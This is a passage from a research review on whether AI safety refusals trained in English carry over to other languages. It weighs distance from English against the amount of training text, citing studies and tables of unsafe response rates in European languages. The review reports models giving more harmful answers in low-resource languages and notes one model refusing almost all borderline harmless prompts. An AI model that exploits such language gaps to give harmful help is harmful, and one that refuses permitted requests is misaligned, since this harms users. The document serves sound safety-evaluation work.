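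The topic classifiers came in three versions. The first used only counts of short character sequences. The second used the same kind of counts, taken after a program had converted every script to Latin letters. The third used mBERT's internal representation of each sentence, so it could draw on whatever mBERT had learned about the language in pretraining.

All of the models did worse when tested on a language other than their training language. The parsers got 78.4% of words right in their training language and 20.6% in others. The character-based topic classifier fell from 66.7% to 20.1%, while the mBERT version fell only from 58.2% to 42.6%.

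To see what predicted success, Blaschke and colleagues took each test language and correlated the scores of all the training languages with their similarity to it. They averaged the correlations over the test languages, counting any that were not statistically significant as zero. The table gives the strongest results.

| Task | Best predictors and average correlations |
|---|---|
| Parsing | Syntactic similarity 0.57, Grambank grammar 0.42, word overlap 0.34 |
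| Tagging | Syntactic similarity 0.37, word overlap 0.33 |
| Topics, from characters | Overlap in three-character sequences 0.65, lexical similarity 0.49, character overlap 0.49 |
| Topics, from Latin letters | Lexical similarity 0.61, overlap in three-character sequences 0.55, family 0.55 |
| Topics, from mBERT | Character overlap 0.27 |

As one would expect, similar syntax was the best predictor of scores on parsing, which is about sentence structure. A classifier given only strings of characters also did best where one would expect, when the strings matched. With mBERT's representations, no form of similarity predicted topic scores at all well.

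Whether mBERT's pretraining included a language predicted accuracy much better than distance did. Topic accuracy averaged 68.3% when pretraining included both the training and test languages, 46.5% when it included only the test language, 36.1% when it included only the training language, and 33.2% when it included neither. The refusal question is about transfer from English, which mBERT's pretraining included, so the closest comparison is 68.3% with 36.1%. That 32-point gap probably overstates the effect of pretraining text, because many of the pretraining languages are also closely related to one another.

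A regression on all the measures together gave a similar result. Its coefficients estimate how much the score changes as a similarity goes from 0 to 1, with everything else held constant. The coefficient for syntactic similarity was 0.53 for parsing and 0.07 for mBERT's topic scores. Having the test language in mBERT's pretraining had a coefficient of 0.26 for topics. Family still had a coefficient of 0.21 and lexical similarity had one of −0.16, but those two measures overlap so much that neither figure means much alone. Missing data also limited the topic regression to 42 languages.

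Applying the study to refusals requires some care. The two character-based classifiers do not use word order, so only the mBERT version provides evidence that word order matters little for classifying topics. The measure of data is also crude, since it records whether mBERT's pretraining included a language but not how much text in that language it included.

Another difference is that Blaschke and colleagues held the test language fixed and varied the training language, whereas safety researchers usually train in English and vary the test language. The advantage of fixing the test language is that the amount of text in it cannot explain differences between scores. But the averages don't show how much the scores of a model trained only in English would vary across test languages.

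In Ng and colleagues' topic test, XLM-R did better with English than with the closest language, but their other results show how unstable such findings are. With mT5 and the same sentences, English did worse than the language chosen by any single distance measure. On a second topic dataset, with 762 mostly low-resource test languages, XLM-R scored 44.9% below the best choice with English and 46.0% below it with the grammatically closest language, so grammar was no help. For parsing, choosing the language by word lists left a shortfall of 27.3%, clearly smaller than the 35.8% for English.

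### Evidence from generative models

Most of these studies used models like mBERT, which fill in missing words and do not write replies. Systems that refuse requests are generative, and the best evidence on transfer between languages in generative models comes from *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025). *ATLAS* studied how languages help or hinder each other during pretraining, across 774 training runs.

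They first trained a model on one language for *d* tokens, set at 42 billion, and recorded how well it predicted text. They then trained a second model on an equal mixture of that language and another, and counted the tokens, *b*, that it needed to predict the first language equally well. The transfer score is:

- Transfer score: (2*d* − *b*) / *d*

Half of the second model's text is in the other language. If the second model needs exactly twice as many tokens as the first, both have trained on the same amount of the first language, so the other language neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If it needs only 1.5 times as many, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the other language hurt. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other signals in training.

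Pairs of languages that share a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Sharing a language family also helped, but less. Both averages are negative, so on average, pairs competed for space in the model more than they helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, followed by French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Hebrew, which has its own script and few close relatives in the sample, was in the top five for 11.

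How much one language helped another did not predict how much the second helped the first (the correlation across all pairs was −0.11). The distance between two languages is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference. Related languages with the same script, such as French and Spanish, helped each other about equally.

Longpre and colleagues take the script effect as a sign that transfer depends largely on shared fragments of words, more than on grammar. They compared languages only by script and family, so they did not test grammar separately. They also measured how well a model learns to predict text in a language, which is necessary for understanding requests but is not the same as carrying over a learned behaviour.

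The study estimates that a model 1.4 times as large can cover four times as many languages, with 32% less text in each, without losing quality. This affects how researchers should count a language's data, because text in other languages makes up for the missing text, much as Dutch text helps a model with Afrikaans.

### How a skill could pass between languages

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms that might explain these results: shared vocabulary, shared sentence structure and shared representations of meaning.

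Shared vocabulary is the simplest of these, and Blaschke and colleagues' topic data allows a test of it because seven of the languages appear in two different scripts, with the same words, grammar and meaning in both. Even with mBERT's representations, classifiers trained on one script scored between 8.3% and 45.6% on the other, compared with 42.2% to 79.9% on the script they were trained on. Part of this loss must come from mBERT's pretraining data, which included some languages in only one of their scripts.

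However, skills can also transfer between languages without any shared tokens. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) describes a model first trained only on English. The researchers then froze its main layers and trained new token representations for a second language with a separate vocabulary. After teaching the model a task in English, they replaced the English token representations with the new ones. Its results were competitive with models trained on many languages together.

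Philippy and colleagues describe experiments that help reconcile these findings. When two teams artificially reduced the vocabulary overlap between languages with similar word order, transfer hardly changed. Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2022) found that overlap mattered most when word orders differed, and another team found that it mattered more when the training language had little pretraining text. Shared vocabulary thus seems most useful when a model has little else connecting the languages.

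The evidence that shared sentence structure helps transfer is strong for parsing and weaker for other tasks. Several teams tested this by rearranging the words of a real language and measuring how much worse transfer became. Random or reversed word order made transfer much worse, while reordering sentences to follow another real language's grammar had a much smaller effect. Philippy and colleagues suspect that experiments with random or reversed order exaggerate the importance of word order, since no natural language looks like shuffled English.

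The third mechanism is that a model may learn to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever language they are in. A skill learned from English would then work in any language the model can convert into those representations, even if that language doesn't resemble English. The separate-vocabulary experiment supports this, and so does Blaschke and colleagues' topic test, where mBERT was about twice as accurate in other languages as the character-based classifiers.

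A model needs a lot of text to form such representations. Philippy and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which a team trained two versions of multilingual BERT on the same 15 languages, one with 200,000 sentences per language and the other with a million. Skills carried over poorly between languages in the first version and far better in the second. Distance cannot explain the improvement, because the languages were the same.

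When Ng and colleagues tested choosing training languages by measurements taken inside the model, the method did about as well as an average of several language distances and was still much less reliable for low-resource languages. If transfer depends mostly on shared meaning, such measurements should predict it better than a linguist's database does. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) proposes the method because a fixed distance cannot reflect what a particular model has learned. For example, a language might be ideal by distance but useless to a model that cannot process its script.

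### What this suggests about refusals

None of these studies tested refusals, so the following is an inference. To refuse a harmful request, a model must first recognise what the request is about, which is more like topic classification than parsing. If that comparison holds, how well refusals carry over from English should depend heavily on the amount of text in a language and little on word order. Shared vocabulary and script should matter most in languages the model handles poorly. Refusals should then carry over well to Japanese, even though it puts its verbs last, and Yoruba's English-like word order should do little to help them carry over.

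Some of the evidence points the other way. A few words are often enough to identify a topic, but whether a request is harmful can depend on how its words fit together. A question about poisoning a neighbour's dog shares most of its vocabulary with one about treating a dog that a neighbour has poisoned. Telling them apart is closer to inference, where Lauscher and colleagues found correlations of 0.87 and 0.88 with syntactic similarity. Detecting abusive language is probably the ordinary task most like recognising harm. Eronen and colleagues studied it in 2022 and, according to Philippy and colleagues, found a medium correlation between performance and similarity on the structural features in WALS.

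None of these tasks tests whether a model that recognises harm also declines to help, because a tagger or topic classifier only has to give the right label.

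## Separating distance from the amount of data

Languages far from English tend to have little text, so unsafe responses would rise with distance even if distance had no effect of its own. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares its own tests in Indian languages with an earlier study's results in European ones. It reports unsafe response rates four to five times as high in Gujarati and Kannada, and concludes that safety training does not generalise to distant language families. But the European languages also had far more text, and the earlier study tested larger models, so distance may not explain the difference. Gujarati is also Indo-European, like English, while Kannada is Dravidian, yet the rates in both rose by similar factors.

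### Holding data constant

The usual remedy is a regression that includes both explanations at once. If *p* is the unsafe response rate in a language, a common form is:

- log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × distance + *c* × log₁₀(data)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the number of harmful answers divided by the number of all other replies. This keeps the predicted rates between 0% and 100%. The equation also uses the logarithm of data volume because volume varies by factors of thousands between languages, and an extra million words should matter much more for Faroese than for German.

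The coefficient *b* measures the effect of distance among languages with the same amount of text. If *b* is 1, the odds of a harmful answer are 1.22 times as high in a language 0.2 further from English. The coefficient *c* measures the effect of the amount of text among languages at the same distance. If *c* is −0.3, ten times as much text lowers the odds by about a quarter. The constant *a* only sets the overall level. If the data explanation is right, *c* should be clearly negative and *b* close to zero, whereas *b* should be positive if distance matters. Distance and the amount of text could also both matter.

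A partial correlation makes the same adjustment and is easier to calculate by hand. It correlates the parts of distance and the unsafe response rate that data volume doesn't predict. In an invented example, the correlation is 0.5 between distance and the unsafe rate, −0.7 between data volume and the unsafe rate, and −0.6 between distance and data volume.

- Partial correlation of distance with the unsafe rate: (0.5 − (−0.7 × −0.6)) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14

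Distance alone appeared to explain 25% of the variation between languages (0.5 squared). With data held constant, it explains about 2% of the remaining variation. The same calculation for data, with distance held constant, gives a partial correlation of −0.58, so most of the data effect remains. With other starting values, the result could just as well be reversed.

### A regression on data alone

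In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) ran a regression across the 24 official languages of the European Union that included the amount of data but not distance from English. They used Google Translate to translate 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, and gave them to five leading models of the time. GPT-4o mini sorted the replies into accepted, rejected and unclear. They measured the amount of data as the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. The shares ranged from 43.8% for English to 0.0044% for Maltese.

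The table gives their results for harmful prompts. The last two columns are rates calculated from their coefficients, assuming natural logarithms and shares in percent.

| Model | Data coefficient | Adjusted p-value | Implied unsafe rate, English | Implied unsafe rate, Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | below 0.001 | 4% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | below 0.001 | 4% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.369 | 1% | 2% |
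| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 0.367 | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.06 | 0.369 | 6% | 3% |

Only Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o gave significantly more harmful answers in languages with less text. The effect may also exist in Claude and Gemini, whose coefficients are two thirds the size of GPT-4o's, but each gave only about 25 to 35 harmful answers in 2,400 replies, too few for the regression to estimate the effect precisely. Llama's coefficient has the opposite sign but could easily be due to chance.

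Refusals of harmless prompts were not significantly related to data volume in any model. These prompts were borderline, chosen because models tend to refuse them by mistake, and Gemini refused close to 90% of them. Its apparent safety in every language may therefore come partly from refusing almost anything that looks dangerous.

### Adding a distance term

The EU languages are a reasonable place to look for a distance effect. Four of the 24 are unrelated to English: Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian are Uralic, and Maltese is Semitic. Their amounts of text overlap with those of the Indo-European languages. Hungarian and Greek, for instance, have almost identical shares. Using the shares that Kanepajs and colleagues list, the correlation between being outside the Indo-European family and the logarithm of data volume is about −0.38, weaker than the −0.6 in the invented example.

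Adding the term would take only a column of distances, from URIEL+ or another database, and one more coefficient. The paper shows its rates for each language in charts, not in a table. It names a public repository for the dataset and code, but the translated prompts are withheld to keep them out of other models' training data.

The estimated effect of data would still depend heavily on two languages, Irish and Maltese. They have far less text than the other 22 and together account for about 45% of the variation in the logarithm of data volume. Maltese is one of the four languages outside the Indo-European family. Though Indo-European, Irish puts its verbs first, so it counts as close to English by ancestry but distant by syntax. Irish and Maltese are also the only two EU languages that ChatGPT and Gemini did not officially support. If developers concentrate their safety examples on supported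 languages, that would produce the same pattern as a shortage of pretraining text.

A similar doubt applies to Mistral. The seven EU languages it listed as supported each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl. Mistral's steep slope could come from safety training in those seven languages rather than from distance or the amount of pretraining data.

### Why more prompts don't help much

The main regression in that study treats its 2,400 replies per model as separate observations, but distance and data volume take only 24 values, one per language. Using a hundred Maltese prompts instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of the unsafe rate in Maltese, but no more evidence about whether Maltese is typical of languages with its distance and amount of text.

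Suppose, again with invented numbers, that true unsafe rates vary between languages with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that measuring each rate with 100 prompts gives a standard error of 3 points. An average over 24 languages then has a standard error of 1.2 points. Using four times as many languages would reduce it to 0.6, while using a hundred times as many prompts per language would reduce it only to 1.0.

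Kanepajs and colleagues also ran a linear regression on the 24 rates, one per language. The adjusted p-values rose to 0.011 for GPT-4o and 0.001 for Mistral, but both effects remained statistically significant.

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) took a pattern of internal activity that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in one language and added it to a model reading another. Rahbar tested whether this strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences less when the two languages were further apart. The 17 languages make 272 ordered pairs, and treating every pair as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006. But each language appears in 32 of the pairs, so they aren't independent. Rahbar then treated the 17 languages as the unit by shuffling the language labels many times and counting how often chance alone gave a trend as strong. The p-value rose to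 0.155, so the result was no longer good evidence for an effect of distance.

The problem is worst when a study has many participants or prompts but very few languages. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared language models with brain scans from 112 people, but in only three languages. They warn that this leaves about one degree of freedom for estimating the effect of distance, and that standard p-values overstate the certainty.

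A sample of 24 languages can reveal only a large effect on refusals. If the languages were all independent, the partial correlation of 0.14 from the earlier example would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.29 to 0.52. Detecting a correlation that small four times out of five would take about 400 languages.

### Related languages as repeated observations

The languages are also not independent. Danish and Swedish resemble each other because they descend from the same language, so similar refusal rates in both are weaker evidence than similar rates in two unrelated languages. Researchers call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 about comparisons between societies (*Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, 2022). Ignoring it makes results look more statistically significant than they are.

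Jäger (2025) gives an example in *Computational Typology*. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have a larger number of distinct speech sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 and an interval well away from zero. When Jäger split the correlation, it was 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. Jäger also used a more detailed model, which follows both traits along the branches of a family tree, and found no sign that they change together. Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably geography combined with historical accident, produced the original correlation.

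The control does not remove every correlation. Jäger also tested whether languages that favour prefixes tend to favour prepositions, and that correlation remained positive within families, at 0.35, once the model accounted for the tree.

The simplest remedy is to sample one language per family, as *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) describes, but this would leave only three languages in the EU set. A regression that gives each family its own baseline can keep all the data, but it treats Spanish as equally related to Portuguese and Greek. Jäger's tree-based model accounts for these different degrees of relatedness, but not for borrowing between neighbouring languages.

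For refusals, both kinds of control have a drawback. If each language family has its own baseline, the regression can't test whether belonging to English's family helps, because the baselines absorb that difference. It can still test grammar and vocabulary by comparing languages in the same family that differ in them, such as Hindi and Spanish, which are both Indo-European but have different word orders.

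### Errors in the data measure

For closed models, outsiders can only guess the amount of training data in each language. Common Crawl publishes the percentage of its web pages in each language, based on automatic detection of each page's main language, but developers often give smaller languages more weight in training than these percentages imply.

Public collections also differ in size. The non-English part of *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large set of web text, is two to three times as big as those of FineWeb and its predecessor, HPLT 2.0, and five times as big as that of the older MADLAD-400. Such differences affect *b* and *c* only when the ratio of text between languages also varies from one collection to another. Tripling the text in every language adds the same constant to each logarithm and leaves *b* and *c* unchanged.

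Errors of that kind exaggerate the effect of distance. In the invented example, suppose researchers cannot observe the true amount of text, so they use web share, which has a correlation of 0.8 with it. If the errors are random, the correlation of data with the unsafe rate shrinks from −0.7 to −0.56, and its correlation with distance from −0.6 to −0.48. The partial correlation of distance with the unsafe rate then rises from 0.14 to 0.32, because the regression removes only part of the data effect and attributes some of the rest to distance. Studying models whose developers publish the mix of languages in their training data would avoid most of this problem.

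### Rates too close to zero

Many recent models give almost no harmful answers to standard test prompts in any common language. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which uses 670 prompts in each of four languages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 for safety in English and 1.00 overall. Scores this uniform leave almost no variation for a regression to attribute to distance or the amount of data. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. Since the overall figure includes English, the model's average in the other three languages must be about 0.49.

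Equal scores at either extreme can also hide real differences between languages. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 3%, so the true rates in two languages with perfect scores could differ by a factor of ten or more. Harder prompts, more prompts, or models that fail more often would make these differences easier to measure. Very high unsafe rates also hide differences, because if a model never refuses harmful prompts in English, its refusal rate can't be any lower in Yoruba.

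### Script, translation and comprehension

Distance from English also correlates with script and translation quality, which are separate from grammar and ancestry. Most of English's close relatives use the Latin alphabet, and machine translation generally works well for them. A regression that omits these two factors will attribute their effects to distance.

Bad translations can raise the unsafe rate even when the model behaves safely. In tests by Kanepajs and colleagues, a Latvian speaker checked 19 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had answered and found that translation had made two of them harmless. One original prompt asked how to take advantage of marginalised groups in business, but the Latvian version asked how to use the advantages of such groups. GPT-4o recommended hiring a diverse workforce, which was counted as a harmful answer.

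Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to measure this across 61 configurations of commercial models and ten languages. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. In their version, the chance of a safe reply depends on:

- how safe the model is in general, with an adjustment for each language
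- how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- how much harder all requests become in a given language
- how much harder one request becomes in that language, beyond the general effect

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the last of these, though a few severe errors, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car", produced some of the most extreme values. Translation could still explain some of the differences between languages. If a system translated everything into Swahili badly, the model would respond differently to all Swahili requests, and the method would attribute that to the language as a whole. The effects of distance and the amount of data are also part of these language-wide differences, and there are only nine values to compare, one for each language other than English.

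A model may also fail to understand a request, and confused replies can look safe. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok, which gave more harmful answers in English than in languages with less text. Only 2.2% of its replies showed that it hadn't understood the request, and correcting for these changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. Confusion was far more common in GPT-4's replies in Zulu and Hmong in 2023, so researchers need to repeat the check for each model and language.

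Adding the model's score on ordinary tasks to the regression, as a control for comprehension, changes what the distance coefficient measures. If a model learns less from each page of a language because the language is unlike English, then distance reduces comprehension, and lower comprehension reduces refusals. Controlling for comprehension removes that part of the distance effect and leaves only the effect distance has on refusals by other routes. The regression is worth estimating both with and without the score, but a distance coefficient near zero in one version does not imply one near zero in the other.

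Measurement may also become less reliable with distance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) found that automatic grading disagreed with human reviewers especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The problem was more extreme in Rahbar's study, where the classifier used to detect grammatical sentences worked no better than guessing in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant languages in the sample. Dropping these four languages halved the share of variation that distance explained, but it also removed most of the distant languages, so Rahbar could not tell how much of the original trend came from the failing classifier. A safety study can avoid this by having speakers of each language grade a sample of replies and reporting the automatic grader's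 accuracy for each language.

### A two-by-two comparison

A more direct approach than statistical adjustment is to choose languages that break the link between distance and data.

| | Little text | Much text |
|---|---|---|
| Near English | Faroese, Luxembourgish | Dutch, German |
| Far from English | Yoruba, Māori | Japanese, Korean |

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) contains about 71 billion words of Dutch but only 87 million of Māori. *FineWeb-2-fao*, the Faroese part of FineWeb2, has 95 million words. Among languages with a lot of text, Japanese and German are a close match because their shares of Common Crawl are almost equal. Korean's share is less than 1%, so Swedish would be a fairer match for it than German.

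As an invented example, suppose the unsafe rate is 5% for languages near English with plenty of text, 8% for distant languages with plenty, 25% for near languages with little text and 40% for distant languages with little. Distance adds 3 percentage points when text is plentiful and 15 when it is scarce. Scarcity adds 20 points near English and 32 far from it. Data would then matter more than distance, and distance would matter mainly where data is scarce. But distance multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 1.65 with plenty of text and by 2 with little, which are similar effects. A claim that distance matters more in low-resource languages therefore depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. Adding a term for distance multiplied by log data to the regression would test the claim.

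The comparison is weakest for languages that are close to English but have little text, because, like Afrikaans, they have larger relatives. Luxembourgish is related to German, and Faroese to Danish and Swedish, so strong refusals in Faroese might owe as much to Danish text as to closeness to English. A fairer comparison would be with a small language that has a large relative but is far from English, such as Karelian, which is close to Finnish. Script also needs to be separated from distance. Japanese and Korean differ from English in writing system as well as grammar, whereas Vietnamese and Indonesian are unrelated to English but use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of text.

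Each group also needs several languages, but the languages near English will all be closely related to one another. Choosing different languages can't avoid this as long as distance is measured from English.

Changing the reference point from English to another language can separate the effect of distance from that of the amount of data. Guo and colleagues did this for brain scans by comparing two models of the same size and design, LLaMA-2-7B, trained on about 90% English text, and Baichuan2-7B, trained on about 55% Chinese. They measured how well each model's internal activity predicted the brain activity of people listening to *The Little Prince*, on a scale where 1 is the best score possible given the noise in the scans. LLaMA scored 0.85 for English listeners and 0.50 for Chinese listeners, while Baichuan scored 0.59 for English and 0.85 for Chinese. Each model scored higher for the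 language that made up most of its training data, so the apparent advantage of English was not specific to English.

For refusals, an experimenter could go further by training two copies of one pretrained model on the same safety examples, one copy in English and the other in Chinese. Both copies would have the same amount of pretraining text in each test language. If refusals in German were stronger after the English examples and refusals in Burmese were stronger after the Chinese ones, the amount of text could not explain the difference.

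## Experiments that train safety in one language and test it in others

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) came close to that experiment in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Using twelve European languages, they trained copies of the same model to refuse in different languages, then tested every copy in every language. They started with versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Other developers had already removed the refusals from these versions.

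They retrained these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example consisted of a request, a preferred reply, which was always a refusal, and a rejected reply, which was usually a harmful answer. DPO makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, while keeping the model fairly close to its starting version.

The RefusEU dataset has 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test requests in each language. The test requests are split equally among 14 kinds of harm, including fraud, defamation and election tampering. Two classifiers labeled each reply as harmful or not, and GPT-4o mini labeled the replies on which they disagreed.

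### Twelve training languages

The researchers trained a separate copy of the 8B model on each language. The table gives unsafe response rates, in percent, for ten of the twelve training languages (rows) and eight of the test languages (columns). The last column gives each copy's average rate over the eleven languages it wasn't trained on, calculated from the full results.

| Trained on | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Slovak | Lithuanian | Latvian | Average, other 11 |
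|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| German | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 15.1 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 8.9 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 26.1 | 12.1 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 19.6 | 8.6 |
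| Czech | 10.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| Slovak | 17.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 11.7 |
| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 22.0 |

Within a column, only the training language changes, so neither the difficulty of the requests nor the amount of text in the test language can explain the differences. Comparisons along a row are less reliable. Language models wrote the requests separately in each language instead of translating them, so the Latvian requests may be harder or easier than the English ones. The rates before retraining also varied widely, from 26.2% in German to 79.0% in Polish.

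All twelve languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet. The experiment can compare branches of the family, such as Slavic and Romance, but it can't show whether refusals would carry over to Japanese or Yoruba.

### Do related languages help each other?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. They base this on finding similar rates for both languages in each pair, whichever language the model was trained on. On its page about the project, NASK, the Polish institute where two of the researchers work, describes these rates as strongly correlated.

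Across the twelve training languages, the published rates for Polish and Czech correlate at 0.94, and those for Spanish and Portuguese at 0.97. But the rates for Polish and Portuguese, which belong to different branches of Indo-European, also correlate at 0.97. Most test languages had low rates after training in English or French and high rates after training in Lithuanian or Latvian, so the rates for many pairs of test languages correlate strongly whether or not the languages are related.

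Safety training in a related language mostly did not carry over better than training in other languages. The unsafe rate in Latvian was 13.8% after training in Lithuanian, Latvian's closest living relative, but 6.2% after training in English and 7.3% after French. The rate in English was 3.9% after training in German and 1.1% after French, and the rate in Polish was 3.9% after Czech and 2.0% after English. For all twelve test languages, the best training language other than the test language itself was either English or French. In seven of the eleven test languages besides English, English examples worked better than examples in the test language.

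Relatedness may still have an effect, because some languages were poor training languages for every test language. Lithuanian training left an average unsafe rate of 16.0% in other languages, and Latvian had the highest average unsafe rate of any test language. A regression fitted to the published rates can account for both by giving each training language and each test language its own level. It predicts a rate of about 25% for Latvian after Lithuanian training. The actual rate was 13.8%, which suggests that Lithuanian training helped Latvian much more than it helped most other languages.

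In the same regression, unsafe rates across all pairs are about 2 percentage points lower when the training and test languages belong to the same branch. Without Lithuanian and Latvian, the difference shrinks to about 0.8 points. Spanish and Portuguese also had lower unsafe rates than predicted when either was the training language and the other was the test language, but Italian had a rate of 13.4% after training in French, where the regression predicts less than 4%. So relatedness may help a little, but the choice of training language matters much more, with average unsafe rates ranging from 2.7% after training in English to 22.0% after training in Latvian.

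Transfer was also stronger in one direction than the other, as in the *ATLAS* pretraining runs. After safety training in English, the unsafe rate in Latvian was 6.2%, but after training in Latvian, the rate in English was 35.0%. Distance can't explain this gap, because it is the same in both directions.

The rates in the English column were 1.1% to 6.6% after training in German or a Romance language, 10.5% to 18.2% after a Slavic language, and 26.6% or more after Lithuanian or Latvian. Llama had learned from more text in English than in any other language, so a lack of English can't explain these differences. They may instead reflect how much text Llama had learned from in each training language, which falls in roughly the same order. A model that reads Latvian badly probably learns less from Latvian refusals. Distance from English could also contribute, since German and the Romance languages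 share more vocabulary with English than the others do.

The quality of the examples may also matter. One reviewer read machine translations of 100 examples in each language and judged the rejected reply dangerous in 96 of the Polish examples and 93 of the English, but only 63 of the Latvian and 57 of the German. If the rejected reply is harmless too, an example teaches the model little about refusing. But this can't be the main factor, because French was the second-best training language even though only 63 of its rejected replies were judged dangerous.

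The study reports only one run for each training language, and some of the results look like noise. For instance, training on Portuguese examples left a higher unsafe rate in Portuguese (4.9%) than training on Spanish examples did (1.9%). Small differences in the table are therefore not worth interpreting.

### Czech and Slovak

The 70B model provides a better comparison of the effects of distance and amount of text. Czech and Slovak are so alike that their speakers usually understand each other, and any sensible measure puts them about equally far from English. But the web has roughly two to three times as much Czech as Slovak. If distance determined how well refusals carry over from English, the two languages should have similar unsafe rates after English-only training.

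The rates were 3.2% in Czech and 13.5% in Slovak. The table gives unsafe rates for the 70B model before retraining and after three kinds of retraining. The six languages in the fourth column are English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

| Test language | Before retraining | English only | Six languages | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 49.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Spanish | 76.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
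| Polish | 88.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Czech | 70.1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Slovak | 72.1 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 73.3 | 19.8 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| Lithuanian | 50.4 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Latvian | 57.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

The gap between Czech and Slovak is hard to dismiss. The two languages started at almost the same rate. With 1,400 requests in each, chance in which requests were tested could explain a gap of about two points, but not one of ten. The Slovak requests do not seem to be harder in general, because Meta's original 70B model, with its refusals intact, had a rate of 2.4% on them and 2.8% on the Czech ones. The gap also appeared in a second training run on six non-Slavic languages, and it almost disappeared when the training included both Czech and Slovak examples.

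The other Slavic languages also fit the data explanation. After English-only training, the unsafe rate rose from Polish to Czech to Slovak to Slovenian, as the amount of web text in each language fell. All four belong to the same branch of the language family, so they are practically the same distance from English on the family tree.

The amount of web text explains the results for Lithuanian and Latvian less well. Both languages have less of it than Slovak, yet their rates of unsafe replies after English-only training were lower, partly because they started lower. As a share of the starting rate, 16% of unsafe replies remained in Lithuanian and 13% in Latvian, compared with 19% in Slovak and 27% in Slovenian, so the difference is smaller on this measure but doesn't reverse. Distance from English is unlikely to explain it, because Slovak and Slovenian would have to be further from English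 than the Baltic languages are, and there is no obvious reason to think so.

Comparisons between these six languages and the western European ones are weaker evidence about the effect of data. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 to follow instructions in eight languages, including all six that the study classes as high-resource. Removing a model's refusals may not erase everything it learned from its original safety training, so the new English examples may have partly restored older refusals in German or Spanish. Comparing Czech with Slovak is fairer because neither is on Meta's list.

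### When the model replies in another language

After English-only training, the 8B model had a much smaller gap than the 70B model, with unsafe rates of 2.4% in Czech and 3.6% in Slovak. This may be because the 8B model often replied in a different language from the request, probably English in most cases. It answered only 41% of the Czech requests in Czech and 23% of the Slovak requests in Slovak, while the 70B model used the language of the request at least 99% of the time.

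A model that refuses in English when asked in Slovak for help with a crime has still withheld that help, but such refusals make the 8B results harder to interpret. The results partly measure whether the model can refuse a Slovak request in English, which may be easier than refusing in Slovak. This could be why the smaller model had a lower average unsafe rate than the larger one in the six lower-resource languages after English-only training, 3.3% compared with 9.1%.

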